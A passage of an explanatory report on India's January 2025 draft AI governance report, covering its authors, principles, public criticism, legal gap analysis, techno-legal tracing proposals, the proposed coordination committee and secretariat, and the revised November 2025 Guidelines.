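# India's January 2025 Draft Report on AI Governance Guidelines

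## Who wrote the report, what it contains and how the public was consulted

The *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (the draft report) is a set of recommendations on how India should govern artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published it for public comment on 6 January 2025. A six-member subcommittee wrote it under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The subcommittee worked under an advisory group chaired by Ajay Kumar Sood, the Indian government's Principal Scientific Adviser. The draft report recommends relying mainly on existing laws and adding a coordinating committee of ministries and regulators, a technical office to serve that committee, a national record of AI incidents and voluntary commitments from companies. After the consultation, MeitY appointed a second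 committee to revise the text and released the result in November 2025 as the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (the 2025 Guidelines).

### AI policy before the report

No single Indian body makes AI policy. MeitY is the lead ministry for technology regulation, while the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser advises the Prime Minister and the cabinet on science. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have great influence too, because both work across agencies. The Reserve Bank of India (the central bank) and the telecom regulator had begun to describe the risks of AI in their own sectors.

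The government sent mixed signals about regulating AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act of 2000, that included the regulation of high-risk AI systems. Then, on 1 March 2024, MeitY surprised the industry with an advisory telling platforms to seek its "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users (Nachiappan 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). MeitY also wanted labels and a consent pop-up to warn users that AI output might be wrong, and metadata to make AI-generated content traceable. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, linked the advisory to an answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave a journalist who asked about the Prime Minister, shortly before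 national elections.

Advisories do not create binding rules under Indian law, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out in *India's foray into regulating AI*. Companies still objected sharply because MeitY had demanded immediate compliance. Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the demand for permission but kept the labelling requirement, according to iTnews Asia's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*. The replacement was still in force in November 2024.

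Mohanty and Sahu traced these swings to disagreement inside the government. MeitY favoured a light touch, but a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention". Another official who worked on AI policy told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. One official also told them that the March advisory reflected another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. That claim rests on a single anonymous interview and was convenient for MeitY, which had just backed down. The wider split is better supported, because officials on each side had stated their positions publicly.

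### The advisory group and the subcommittee

MeitY had created both bodies before the March advisory. Their founding memoranda appear in full in the Delhi High Court's order of 21 November 2024 in *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India*, a case about deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people). MeitY filed the memoranda to show the judges what it was doing about AI.

The memorandum of 25 September 2023 set up an "Advisory Group on AI for India Specific Regulatory AI Framework" with nine seats. Besides the Principal Scientific Adviser, the members were:

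- the secretaries (senior civil servants) of MeitY and of the Department of Science and Technology
- two further MeitY officials, from its cyber law and emerging technologies divisions
- a representative of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the president of NASSCOM, the IT industry's main association
- Ravindran
- Hitesh Jain of the law firm Parinam Law Associates

MeitY gave the group eight tasks, ranging from drafting policies and regulations to designing testing and certification. One was to advise on "enabling techno-legal AI ready frameworks". A techno-legal approach supplements legal rules with technical tools that trace, check or enforce compliance. The group's assignment included this idea more than a year before it appeared in the draft report.

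A second memorandum, dated 9 November 2023, created the subcommittee. Ravindran chaired it. The other members were Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT (a think tank for the software product industry), Debjani Ghosh of NASSCOM, Jain, and two MeitY officials, Notan Roy and Kavita Bhatia. No digital rights or consumer group was represented, although the chairman could invite other experts. MeitY asked for a gap analysis and recommendations for a framework of guidelines to make AI trustworthy and responsible, "including self-assessment". It wanted a first draft within six weeks.

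On 21 November 2024 the government's lawyer told the court that the subcommittee had reported to the advisory group, the advisory group had reported to the government, and the government was still examining the result. MeitY did not release the draft report until about six weeks later.

### What the draft report contains

The draft report was not binding. MeitY had asked the subcommittee for recommendations, and IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, presented the text as recommendations. The report has three main parts: principles and ways of applying them, an analysis of gaps in existing law and institutions, and the recommendations.

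The subcommittee declined to define AI, although the advisory group's terms of reference included "identifying India specific definitions". Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, later told Parliament that the field was changing quickly and the definition should stay adaptable, according to the business news site Storyboard18. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, acknowledged that the subcommittee had given reasons but still asked it to set out the scope of AI at the start, since different systems do different jobs. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) objected more fundamentally, calling AI a marketing term for machine learning applications that have been in use for thirty years and arguing that "governing AI" amounts to governing all digital technology. The lack of a definition does little harm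 to a list of general principles, but it matters more once an office has to decide which events count as AI incidents.

The principles number eight. Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, a summary for the law firm Saikrishna & Associates, set them out in roughly these terms:

- Transparency: users receive enough information to understand the AI system they are dealing with.
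- Accountability: developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, take responsibility for how the systems work and what results.
- Safety, reliability and robustness: systems withstand errors and misuse, and undergo regular monitoring.
- Privacy and security: systems comply with data protection law and respect users' privacy.
- Fairness and non-discrimination: systems are inclusive and do not perpetuate bias.
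- Human-centred values and "do no harm": people oversee AI systems, which respect the rule of law and keep adverse effects on society to a minimum.
- Inclusive and sustainable innovation: AI benefits everyone and serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- Digital by design governance: digital technology helps to govern AI systems and to secure their compliance with the law.

To put the principles into practice, the subcommittee recommended examining AI systems across a life cycle of development, deployment and "diffusion", considering all the actors involved together, and using technology for governance. The Centre for Internet & Society could not find the three-stage life cycle in the major literature and asked for a justification. The Cell for Law and Technology, a group at the law school NLIU Bhopal, warned in its *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance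 Guidelines* (2025) that engineers already use "diffusion" for a family of generative models, a problem that a different term would solve. The Centre made a more serious point about actors. A government body can supply the data, build the system, deploy it and use it, so responsibilities attached to separate roles may all fall on one organisation.

The draft report ends with six recommendations:

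1. Establish an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or Governance Group.
2. Set up a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY to support it.
3. Create an AI incident database.
4. Engage industry to make voluntary commitments on transparency.
5. Examine the suitability of technological measures against AI risks.
6. Form a sub-group to work with MeitY on measures for the proposed Digital India Act.

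Lawyers paraphrased the recommendation on technological measures differently. Rishikaa and Singh wrote that it calls for examining whether such measures are appropriate and viable. The law firm Fox Mandal described a much stronger commitment, to investigate and implement them so that authorities could identify and monitor harm in real time across sectors. The Centre for Internet & Society commented on the other five recommendations but not this one.

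A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, judged that several recommendations would go beyond the light-touch approach MeitY favoured if the government carried them out, but that the emphasis on voluntary commitments might weaken them. Rishikaa and Singh thought the report's treatment was cursory and wanted a timetable for implementation.

### Objections to the principles

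Several respondents objected to the subcommittee's use of AI principles from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The Centre for Internet & Society said that OECD members tend to have wider internet access and higher literacy than India, so "digital by design governance" could shut out many Indians. It proposed mapping the principles published by international bodies and civil society and choosing those that mattered most for India. Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues argued in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'* that poorer countries need AI more urgently, to improve public services and access to them, and so weigh its risks and rewards differently. They concluded that India should write principles for the Global South.

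The criticism that the report borrowed its principles from abroad is only partly fair. The subcommittee also called the NITI Aayog and NASSCOM principles a good Indian baseline, in a passage that Dadhich and colleagues themselves quoted. Neither submission showed that transparency or fairness means something different in India. The concern about digital exclusion is better supported, because it relates to one specific principle and a known fact about the population.

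The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, wanted the principles to rest instead on Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution, which guarantee equality, free expression, and life and personal liberty. It noted that NITI Aayog's earlier principles had recognised "constitutional morality", whereas the subcommittee said almost nothing about how to apply it. Constitutional rights traditionally bind the state, while private companies build and run much of the AI in use, but the foundation argued that the Supreme Court had already extended accountability to private actors with great influence over people's rights. Its case is strongest where the state itself uses AI, as in policing or distributing welfare. The Centre for Internet & Society similarly said that if the subcommittee lists individuals among the actors, it should give them rights and means of redress as well as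 liabilities.

The most common complaint was that the principles were too general to guide decisions. The Internet Governance Project saw little value in them without evidence about the distinct problems of particular applications. Students and faculty at NLIU Bhopal asked who would carry out the "regular" monitoring and what would happen when it turned up a problem. They also asked whether accountability covered only developers and deployers or also integrators, the firms that sit between them in the supply chain. They found no threshold for a "complex ethical dilemma" or an "adverse outcome", and no distinction between transparency (how a system works) and explainability (why it reached a given decision).

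Dadhich and colleagues criticized the report for lacking risk tiers. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk and reserves its heavy duties for the higher ones, while the subcommittee's principles apply equally to a spelling checker and to biometric surveillance. The critics feared that this would deter harmless innovation, which seems overstated because the principles have no legal force. The subcommittee had preferred to begin with a common baseline rather than categories, reasoning that risk depends on where people deploy a system as well as on what it can do, and that harm can spread from one sector to another.

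The Internet Freedom Foundation and the Internet Governance Project both found the principles vague but wanted opposite remedies. The Foundation asked for binding rules, with independent audits and stricter treatment of high-risk systems. The Project preferred to leave many questions of liability to contracts and to keep state intervention for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis and aircraft navigation.

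### The consultation

MeitY first gave the public until 27 January 2025 to comment on the draft. The Internet Freedom Foundation and other civil society groups protested that about 20 days was too short, and MeitY moved the deadline to 27 February. The Internet Governance Project posted its comments during the extra month, on 24 February, and NLIU Bhopal dated its letter 27 February.

The foundation still considered the process too narrow, because MeitY took comments only through an online form and published its documents only in English. It asked for documents in other languages and for public hearings, in line with the government's own 2014 policy on consultation before legislation. It also asked MeitY to publish every submission and invite replies. It is unclear whether the ministry did so, but several respondents, including the Centre for Internet & Society, posted their own submissions.

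Official figures for the response differ widely. On 19 March 2025 Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that MeitY had received more than 100 suggestions. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, released that November, counted more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. The annex that gives the higher figure does not break it down or mention the earlier one. The difference between "suggestions" and "submissions" does not explain the gap, since one submission can contain many suggestions and the count of suggestions should therefore be higher.

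### The July 2025 committee and the 2025 Guidelines

In July 2025 MeitY formed a drafting committee to review the comments and prepare a new text. Ravindran was again the chair, and Ghosh, Sharma and Bhatia also returned, so four of the subcommittee's six members helped judge criticism of their own draft. The new members included the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, officials from MeitY and the telecom department, and Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the Carnegie India paper. The committee again included no digital rights or consumer group.

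Sood presented the 2025 Guidelines on 5 November. A news report that LexisNexis carried as *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) called them a "significantly changed revision" of the January draft. The change is plain in the principles. In place of the earlier eight, the committee adopted seven "sutras":

- Trust is the Foundation: AI will not spread widely unless people have confidence in the technology and in those who build and supervise it.
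- People First: humans keep the last word over AI systems wherever possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: governance encourages the adoption of AI in the service of national goals.
- Fairness & Equity: developers design and test systems so that the results do not discriminate, least of all against marginalised groups.
- Accountability: each party's responsibility depends on its role, the risk of harm and the care that the rules demand of it.
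- Understandable by Design: users and regulators receive clear explanations, as far as the technology allows.
- Safety, Resilience & Sustainability: systems detect anomalies early, withstand shocks and use resources sparingly.

The committee adapted its seven principles from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank of India committee had published in August 2025. Ravindran had served on that committee too, according to *Advisory Activities*, a page from his research centre, CeRAI. The new list therefore has an Indian source, though none of its seven headings refers to constitutional rights. Privacy and "digital by design governance" no longer have their own headings. "Innovation over Restraint" is new, and under it regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution when other things are equal. The committee also added a glossary that defines AI, which the subcommittee had avoided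 doing.

The sutras make up the first of the document's four parts. The second contains recommendations under six "pillars": infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The third is an action plan that divides the work into short, medium and long term, and the fourth contains practical guidance for companies and regulators. The committee kept much of what the subcommittee had proposed, including the reliance on existing law, the voluntary measures and the whole-of-government approach, in which ministries and regulators govern AI together through a shared mechanism. It saw no need for a separate AI law at the current level of risk, but allowed for targeted amendments and for regulators to make some voluntary measures compulsory as the industry matures.

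## Existing law, its gaps and the use of technology to enforce it

The subcommittee based its preference for existing law on a review of four areas: deepfakes, cybersecurity, copyright and bias. It was confident about the law on deepfakes, but on copyright and bias it mostly raised questions for others to answer. USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US–India business group, links the preference for existing law to a general wish for light regulation, since regulation has costs.

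### Deepfakes

The subcommittee relied mainly on the Information Technology (IT) Act of 2000 and India's criminal code. Lexplosion's *MeitY Invites Public Comments on AI Governance Guidelines* lists the main provisions of the IT Act. Section 66D punishes cheating by personation, Section 66E punishes capturing and publishing private images without consent, and the Act also prohibits transmitting obscene material. According to Rishikaa and Singh, the subcommittee considered existing safeguards sufficient to deal with malicious deepfakes, but it found a lack of technical means to detect them and remove them before they cause serious harm.

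IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, objected that the offences of cheating and obscenity do not cover many deepfakes. For example, a fabricated video of a politician insulting a community may not be obscene or involve cheating anyone. Other criminal laws might apply, but only to some of these videos. IT for Change pointed to Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which requires those who deploy systems that generate deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Such a duty would fill much of this gap because it applies whatever the video shows.

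The Cell for Law and Technology at NLIU Bhopal criticized the subcommittee for overlooking the surge of deepfakes during Indian elections. It asked whether India needs a deepfake law, or at least rules under Section 66D.

Indian law gives intermediaries such as Google and Airtel a "safe harbour" from liability for what other people post, provided that they do not select or modify the content. The subcommittee observed that providers and deployers of AI systems often do select or modify content, so they cannot claim this protection by default (Hindustan Times, 2025). It made no recommendation on this point.

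### Cybersecurity and personal data

For cybersecurity, the subcommittee pointed to four sources of law:

- the rules and directions governing CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team
- the 2013 rules on protecting critical information infrastructure
- the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the data protection act)
- laws for particular sectors

The draft report raised the concern that AI lets people without technical training carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and it concluded that the authorities should strengthen how they apply the existing cybersecurity framework to AI. The Cell for Law and Technology found this conclusion vague and wanted the subcommittee to name the legislation it meant. It also asked whether the product liability chapter of the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 could extend to developers and distributors of AI systems. This would help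 people harmed by a faulty AI product, because cybersecurity rules do not in themselves give them anyone to claim against.

The draft report discusses data protection only briefly, as part of cybersecurity. Sriya Sridhar, a legal academic writing in Tech Policy Press, called its omission of the use of personal data to train AI models a "big miss". The omission matters because Dadhich and colleagues read the data protection act as letting AI companies freely process publicly available data, which they regarded as helpful to Indian developers. The Cell for Law and Technology wanted people and organisations to be able to opt out when developers train on public datasets, and noted that the subcommittee had not provided for this.

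### Copyright

The Copyright Act of 1957 gives copyright holders the exclusive right to copy and store their works. Developers copy very large numbers of works to train foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others use to build applications. The subcommittee said that doing so without permission "can lead to infringement".

Section 52(1)(a)(i) allows "fair dealing" with a work for private or personal use, including research. The subcommittee called this exception "extremely narrow". It read the exception as protecting non-profit research for personal use that does not compete with the original work, but not commercial research or research by non-profit institutions. The subcommittee asked whether the law should let developers train on bulk data without each copyright holder's approval, and with what safeguards, but did not propose an answer.

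The Centre for Internet & Society replied that it was "premature and unfounded" to presume that training infringes copyright. It argued that training makes "non-expressive" use of works, meaning that the developer extracts patterns from a text or picture and does not offer it to an audience. The Centre also argued that the fair dealing provision is more open-ended than the other exceptions in Section 52.

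The argument about non-expressive use is better, because even a generous reading of "private or personal use" would hardly cover a company that trains a model to sell it. The Centre itself urged lawmakers to develop suitable exceptions if India wants its own foundation models, which suggests that current law does not clearly permit such training. The Centre also somewhat overstated the subcommittee's position, since "can lead to infringement" is weaker than a presumption.

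Dadhich and colleagues were more concerned about the lack of a decision than about who had read the statute correctly. They suggested either following the EU, where developers may mine publicly available text and data unless the rights holder opts out, or creating a licensing system under which AI companies pay reasonable fees. Without either, they expected more lawsuits like the one between the news agency ANI and OpenAI, and thought the uncertainty would discourage private developers.

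The subcommittee also asked how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated work to count as its author. The Centre for Internet & Society recommended a public consultation on this. The Cell for Law and Technology noted that the subcommittee had left out patents and trademarks, although patent law assumes a human inventor and trademark law depends on whether a human buyer would confuse two brands.

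### Bias and discrimination

The subcommittee asked whether current laws deal adequately with bias, and limited its concern to biases that are "legally or socially prohibited". The Cell for Law and Technology considered "socially prohibited" impossible to define in a country as varied as India. It also asked why the definition excluded technical faults, such as training on an unrepresentative sample, when they can have the same effect.

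The Internet Governance Project saw little need for new rules. It argued that gender discrimination is already illegal in India, so anyone who can prove that an AI application discriminates can challenge it under existing law. But the subcommittee had noted that people may not recognise discrimination when it happens to them, and may struggle to prove intent when they do. For example, when a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant usually sees only the refusal.

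The Internet Freedom Foundation also described "proxy discrimination", in which a system never uses caste or religion but relies on other data that correlate closely with them. It also mentioned gig workers, whose tasks and pay depend on algorithms that outsiders can rarely inspect. In its view, laws written for human decision-makers often do not provide for such cases. These examples support the subcommittee's doubts more than the Project's confidence. They also suggest that a right to know how a system reached its decision would help more than another ban on discrimination.

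### How the techno-legal approach would work

The subcommittee doubted that "command-and-control" regulation, in which an authority sets rules and checks whether companies obey them, could keep up with AI. It considered the models, applications and companies too varied and too quick to change. It therefore recommended a techno-legal approach, in which technology overseen by people would fill some of the gaps in enforcement.

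The approach begins with a map of where risks arise and who is involved. Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* explains the three life-cycle stages. Development covers design, training and testing. Deployment covers putting the system into operation. Diffusion covers the long-term effects once many sectors have adopted it. The subcommittee also identified five kinds of actor:

- data principals, the people whom the data describe
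- data providers
- AI developers, including those who build models
- AI deployers, including those who build and distribute apps
- end users, both businesses and citizens

The Cell for Law and Technology wanted to add investors and government bodies to the list.

Each participant would receive an "immutable and unique" identity so that the system could record its actions. The subcommittee took the idea from MeitY's consent artefacts, which are digital records of a person's permission to share data. Together with the contracts between participants, the records would form a "liability chain" showing how to divide responsibility for a harm. The subcommittee hoped that participants would then demand good behaviour from their suppliers, and that the industry could largely regulate itself.

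Developers would also add watermarks, signals embedded in content that software can detect. Finally, developers and deployers would help trace unlawful information to its source when the government makes a valid request. Permitted grounds would include preventing, investigating and prosecuting crimes and "security incidents". The Cell for Law and Technology asked for clearer definitions of "security incidents" and "unlawful information", so that users could foresee when they might be liable.

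Dadhich and colleagues objected that consent artefacts were not designed to identify every participant in a chain. A consent artefact records a permission but does not show who built a model or altered its output. iSPIRT, the think tank of subcommittee member Sharad Sharma, proposed a *DEPA AI Chain* that gives some idea of what the government would have to add. It would assign identifiers to datasets, link each person's identifier to their data and consent artefact, and record each step from consent through training to distribution. Cryptographic links between the records would reveal later tampering. To protect privacy, the chain could store descriptions of the data instead of the data. iSPIRT claimed only that this "may assist" in allocating liability.

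### An illustration: tracing a deepfake video

Suppose that India has adopted all the tools the subcommittee described and that, three days before an election, a video appears in which a candidate seems to announce their withdrawal.

1. The model developer has an identifier, and its model puts a watermark in every video. The watermark shows which model made the clip. If the maker used a freely downloadable model and switched the watermark off, the trail ends here.
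2. The app builder pays for access to the model and has its own identifier. Its log links the video to a customer account and a time. This works only if the app keeps logs and takes part in the scheme, which a foreign app might not do.
3. The user downloads the video, records it again from a screen and sends it to friends through an encrypted messaging service. The app's log contains the user's identifier, unless the user opened the account with false details. Re-recording strips out any information attached to the file and may damage the watermark. The messaging company cannot read the message.
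4. A stranger receives the video and posts it on a public platform. The platform knows who uploaded it. If the watermark has survived, the platform can label the video and investigators can work back to the app and the user. If not, the records identify only the stranger, who may have believed the video was real.

A complete chain could show, for example, that the app builder had switched off a filter against impersonation, but a law or contract would still have to determine whether that made the builder liable. The tools also work best on people who do not try to avoid them, so they are more useful for dividing liability among established companies than for catching a determined forger.

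### Objections to tracing and automated compliance

The subcommittee acknowledged that automated tools could affect fundamental rights. It called for periodic reviews of whether they are secure, accurate, fair and compatible with rights such as free speech and privacy. The Cell for Law and Technology agreed, adding that Indian courts have said little about free speech and the algorithmic regulation of content. It suggested looking at *Moody v. NetChoice*, a US Supreme Court case on the subject.

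Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, objected to tracing on end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. These services would have to change their basic design to assign an identifier to every user and follow a message from person to person, and could no longer offer the privacy and security that people use them for. Access Now preferred better tools for reporting abuse and provenance systems that let users check where a file came from. These alternatives would not identify the forger in the example above, and tracing might also fail to, but they would help recipients judge the video without exposing everyone else's messages.

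Businesses had a different complaint. Rautray (2025), in *AI Governance Guidelines*, an article for the law firm Anagram Partners, argued that building compliance into every AI tool ignores how differently the tools are used. If a company buys AI software that can process personal data but never uses it for that, requiring the vendor to build in a consent artefact from the outset would be premature. Regulators could meet this objection by applying the requirement only once a company starts using the software to process personal data.

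Rautray also feared that labels would make viewers suspicious of AI-generated material, which is often used to improve content without drawing attention. This is a weak argument against labelling deepfakes, because those labels are meant to raise some suspicion, but it is a stronger argument against labelling ordinary retouching.

The Centre for Internet & Society supported its warning about digital exclusion with research on a programme in Andhra Pradesh that used blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared database, for land records. The programme had some success but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The Centre recommended that the government strengthen existing institutions and assess the capacity of central and state authorities before relying on technical measures. It also questioned whether Indian data were good enough, because its survey on AI in healthcare had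 found quality problems and some reliance on data from richer countries. The land records case is more relevant to proposals that would require citizens to file complaints or give consent online. It does not show that watermarks would exclude anyone, because it involved a public service and not AI oversight.

The Internet Governance Project doubted that watermarks, labels and fact-checking tools would sufficiently reduce the risks of AI, especially bias and misuse. The four-part review supports this doubt, since a watermark can show that a video is synthetic but not whether a lender's software disadvantages a caste.

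Sridhar found a more basic ambiguity in the term "techno-legal". It could mean regulation by design, which would oblige companies to build legal requirements into their systems, or it could mean giving regulators better technology, which need not impose any new duty on companies. For example, requiring every video model to add a watermark would be regulation by design, while giving the police a deepfake detector would fit the second meaning. The subcommittee proposed elements of both without choosing between them, so companies could not tell what the approach would require.

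Sridhar had similar doubts about how the report's other regulatory ideas fitted together. The subcommittee compared licensing particular companies with regulating particular activities and preferred to start with activities, but it did not make clear whether it wanted a statute to enforce this.

### The Digital India Act sub-group

The subcommittee's one recommendation on new legislation was to form a sub-group to work with MeitY on the proposed Digital India Act. The sub-group would suggest ways to harmonise the law for digital industries, increase regulators' technical capacity and improve complaint handling. The subcommittee favoured "digital by design" adjudication, including online dispute resolution, in which people file and settle disputes over the internet. This could make small claims cheaper to pursue, but it would need an offline alternative to avoid the exclusion the Centre for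 Internet & Society feared.

The Digital India Act had stalled. MeitY held meetings about it in March and May 2023 and presented plans that included testing high-risk AI systems and making algorithms accountable. It had not circulated a draft, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. In January 2025, the month the draft report appeared, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the ministry was in no hurry and existing law was sufficient for now. The sub-group would therefore have been advising on a bill the ministry was not pursuing. The Centre for Internet & Society asked for clarity on the Act's status and noted that if it replaced the IT Act, parts of the subcommittee's legal review would be outdated.

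### What the government did next

In the 2025 Guidelines, MeitY continued to rely on existing law, but the drafting committee recommended searching systematically for gaps before amending it. Sharma (2025), in *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled*, reported that the committee singled out the rules on intermediaries for eventual review. The subcommittee's remark about safe harbour had thus become a proposal to re-examine the law.

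India also kept the techno-legal approach. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, described the 2025 Guidelines as principle-based and techno-legal. The Principal Scientific Adviser's office also published a white paper on a techno-legal framework for AI in 2026.

The government went further on deepfakes than the draft report, in which the subcommittee had only wanted to examine whether labelling was suitable. MeitY drafted an amendment to its 2021 rules for online intermediaries, which Lakshané's *Comments on the draft amendment* discusses. The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and legally require platforms to label synthetic content. Large social media companies must also ask uploaders to declare whether their material is AI-generated, and must use technical measures to check the answer. In the election example, the platform would now have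 to ask the stranger whether the video was synthetic, but a stranger who believed it was real would answer no, and the platform would have to detect the fake itself.

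## The coordination committee and its technical secretariat

India's telecom regulator supervises telecom companies and the Reserve Bank supervises banks, but one vendor can sell the same AI model to both. The subcommittee found that departments and regulators were each examining AI within their own field, which, according to Mondaq's summary, left gaps where risks cross sectors. The subcommittee still wanted specialist regulators, according to a legal update on Creative First, a film industry website, but its whole-of-government approach was meant to ensure that someone also looked at AI as a whole.

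The Centre for Internet & Society thought the subcommittee assumed too much about what the government knew. The Centre's research on healthcare, a heavily regulated sector, had found large gaps in shared knowledge about which data developers use, where they build their models and which partnerships they enter. A health regulator that does not know which models hospitals use can share little about them with other regulators, such as a bank regulator.

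### The Coordination Committee

The subcommittee recommended that MeitY and the Principal Scientific Adviser set up an "empowered mechanism", the Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group (the Coordination Committee). It would be permanent and meet regularly. Hindustan Times reported that the Principal Scientific Adviser could head it.

Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* says official members would come from government departments and regulators, and non-official members from industry and universities. The subcommittee hoped this mix would bring in the views of AI developers, data providers and users. Tech Policy Press suggested starting with sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank and the telecom regulator.

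The Coordination Committee would have several tasks:

- bringing the separate efforts of ministries and regulators into a common plan
- issuing joint guidance
- working to strengthen existing laws and encourage self-regulation
- making sure that the government can see and assess the risks of AI systems, especially those of private companies that currently deal with no regulator
- encouraging the creation of Indian and sector-specific datasets for testing whether AI models are fair

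The last two tasks would fill gaps that no sector regulator is well placed to fill. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants may not answer to any sector regulator. And a developer who tests that software only on American data won't learn how it treats different castes.

The subcommittee wanted better information before any new regulation because it held that regulation imposes costs on everyone, so the risk of harm must be "real and specific" to justify it. A regulator that sees only one sector may mistake a widespread fault for an isolated one, or the reverse.

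### Why it would have no statutory powers

Parliament creates a statutory body by an Act, which also sets its powers. The subcommittee advised against giving the Coordination Committee or its secretariat this status for now. It said the decision would first need "significant analysis of gaps, requirements, and possible unintended outcomes", in a passage that the Centre for Internet & Society cites.

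The Coordination Committee would therefore depend on its members' powers, although the report called it "empowered". It could publish guidance on testing credit models, but only the Reserve Bank could require banks to follow it. The committee could not fine companies or compel them to hand over records.

There was a good case for waiting before setting up the body by Act, because the government did not yet know which powers it would need and an Act is slow to pass and amend. But a minister can change a non-statutory body's chair, members and tasks without Parliament's approval. The Centre accepted the subcommittee's reasons but wanted other checks and balances to replace those an Act would have provided.

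### The Technical Secretariat

The Coordination Committee's members would have full-time jobs elsewhere, so the subcommittee proposed a Technical Secretariat, housed in MeitY, to do the detailed work. The secretariat would advise the committee on technical questions and be the contact point for the bodies involved. MeitY could staff it with officials on deputation (temporary transfer) from other departments and with experts from industry.

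The secretariat's first job would be to develop a "systems-level understanding" of AI in India, covering who builds, supplies and uses which systems, and how a fault in one place might spread. According to the Internet Governance Project, it would use this understanding to identify gaps, and would develop metrics and protocols for holding people accountable for AI systems. It would also run the AI incident database, negotiate voluntary commitments with industry and examine technical measures such as watermarks.

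The Project noted that many global bodies had already developed metrics or kept incident databases, and recommended that MeitY use these instead of creating new ones. This would save time on general measures, such as how often a model gives a wrong answer, but would help less with measures of caste bias or of performance in Indian languages, where the secretariat would have more to add.

### An illustration: a question from the insurance regulator

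Suppose both bodies exist as the subcommittee described them, and India's insurance regulator receives complaints that health insurers are refusing applicants from certain districts.

1. The regulator finds that three insurers score applicants with a model from the same vendor. It can question the insurers, but it does not supervise the vendor and cannot tell who else uses the model. It asks the Technical Secretariat.
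2. The secretariat checks its map of the AI ecosystem and finds that several banks use the model to assess loans. Its staff propose a common measure: the refusal rate in each district among applicants with similar records. They send a briefing to the Coordination Committee.
3. At the next meeting, the Reserve Bank's representative reports similar complaints from borrowers. An academic member suspects that the vendor trained the model mostly on data from large cities. The members agree on joint guidance that companies should test such models on data from every region where they use them.
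4. The insurance regulator turns the guidance into a binding instruction to insurers, under its own Act. The Reserve Bank decides to study the matter further. The Coordination Committee cannot overrule it, so for the time being the same model faces a compulsory test in insurance and none in banking.

The regulator has learned something it could not have found out alone, but applicants benefit only if each regulator then acts. The process also relies on the secretariat's map, which would be incomplete if companies did not have to report which models they use.

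### Responses to the two proposals

Respondents liked the idea of coordination. The Internet Governance Project, which was sceptical of much of the draft report, called the Coordination Committee a good approach in principle because it would help authorities reach a common understanding of issues that span their fields. Tech Policy Press also preferred it to fragmented regulation, since AI touches areas of law as different as intellectual property and consumer protection.

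The Centre for Internet & Society agreed that coordination would help but doubted that it would be enough. It compared a credit-scoring system that wrongly excludes borrowers with a system that diagnoses disease. Both make predictions from data, and a common framework could cover some of the testing, but the harms differ, so the details of the tests must differ too. The Centre wanted the government to identify which questions need a cross-sector meeting and which need deeper work within one sector. This is a sensible amendment to the proposal rather than a reason to reject it, because the subcommittee had not suggested taking work away from the sector regulators.

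Competition is a good example of a question that needs several authorities. The subcommittee wanted to prevent unfair trade practices and market dominance as AI grows. The Centre pointed out that these problems can arise at any stage, from chips and computing power to data and models, and asked whether the Competition Commission of India had the capacity to deal with them.

The secretariat's place inside MeitY drew more criticism. RegHorizon (2025), a policy consultancy, warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it should oversee. It feared that AI projects run by the government or by large technology companies would get preferential treatment. The Internet Governance Project asked for checks and balances in setting up both bodies but did not specify any. The Centre was more concrete, and proposed four safeguards for the secretariat:

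- protection for officials' autonomy in making decisions
- a cap on the percentage of industry representatives
- full disclosure of the experts' affiliations
- seats for civil society

The cap and the disclosure rule address capture by industry and would place little burden on the government, but they would not prevent favouritism towards the government's own projects. That is a real danger because MeitY promotes and funds AI as well as making policy for it, and officials on deputation may hesitate to criticise the ministry that employs them. Civil society members could raise such problems, but protecting officials' autonomy would probably matter more, and the Centre did not explain how to do that. One option would have been to house the secretariat outside MeitY, such as in the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, though it would then have been further from the officials who draft technology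 rules.

### Three bodies in the 2025 Guidelines

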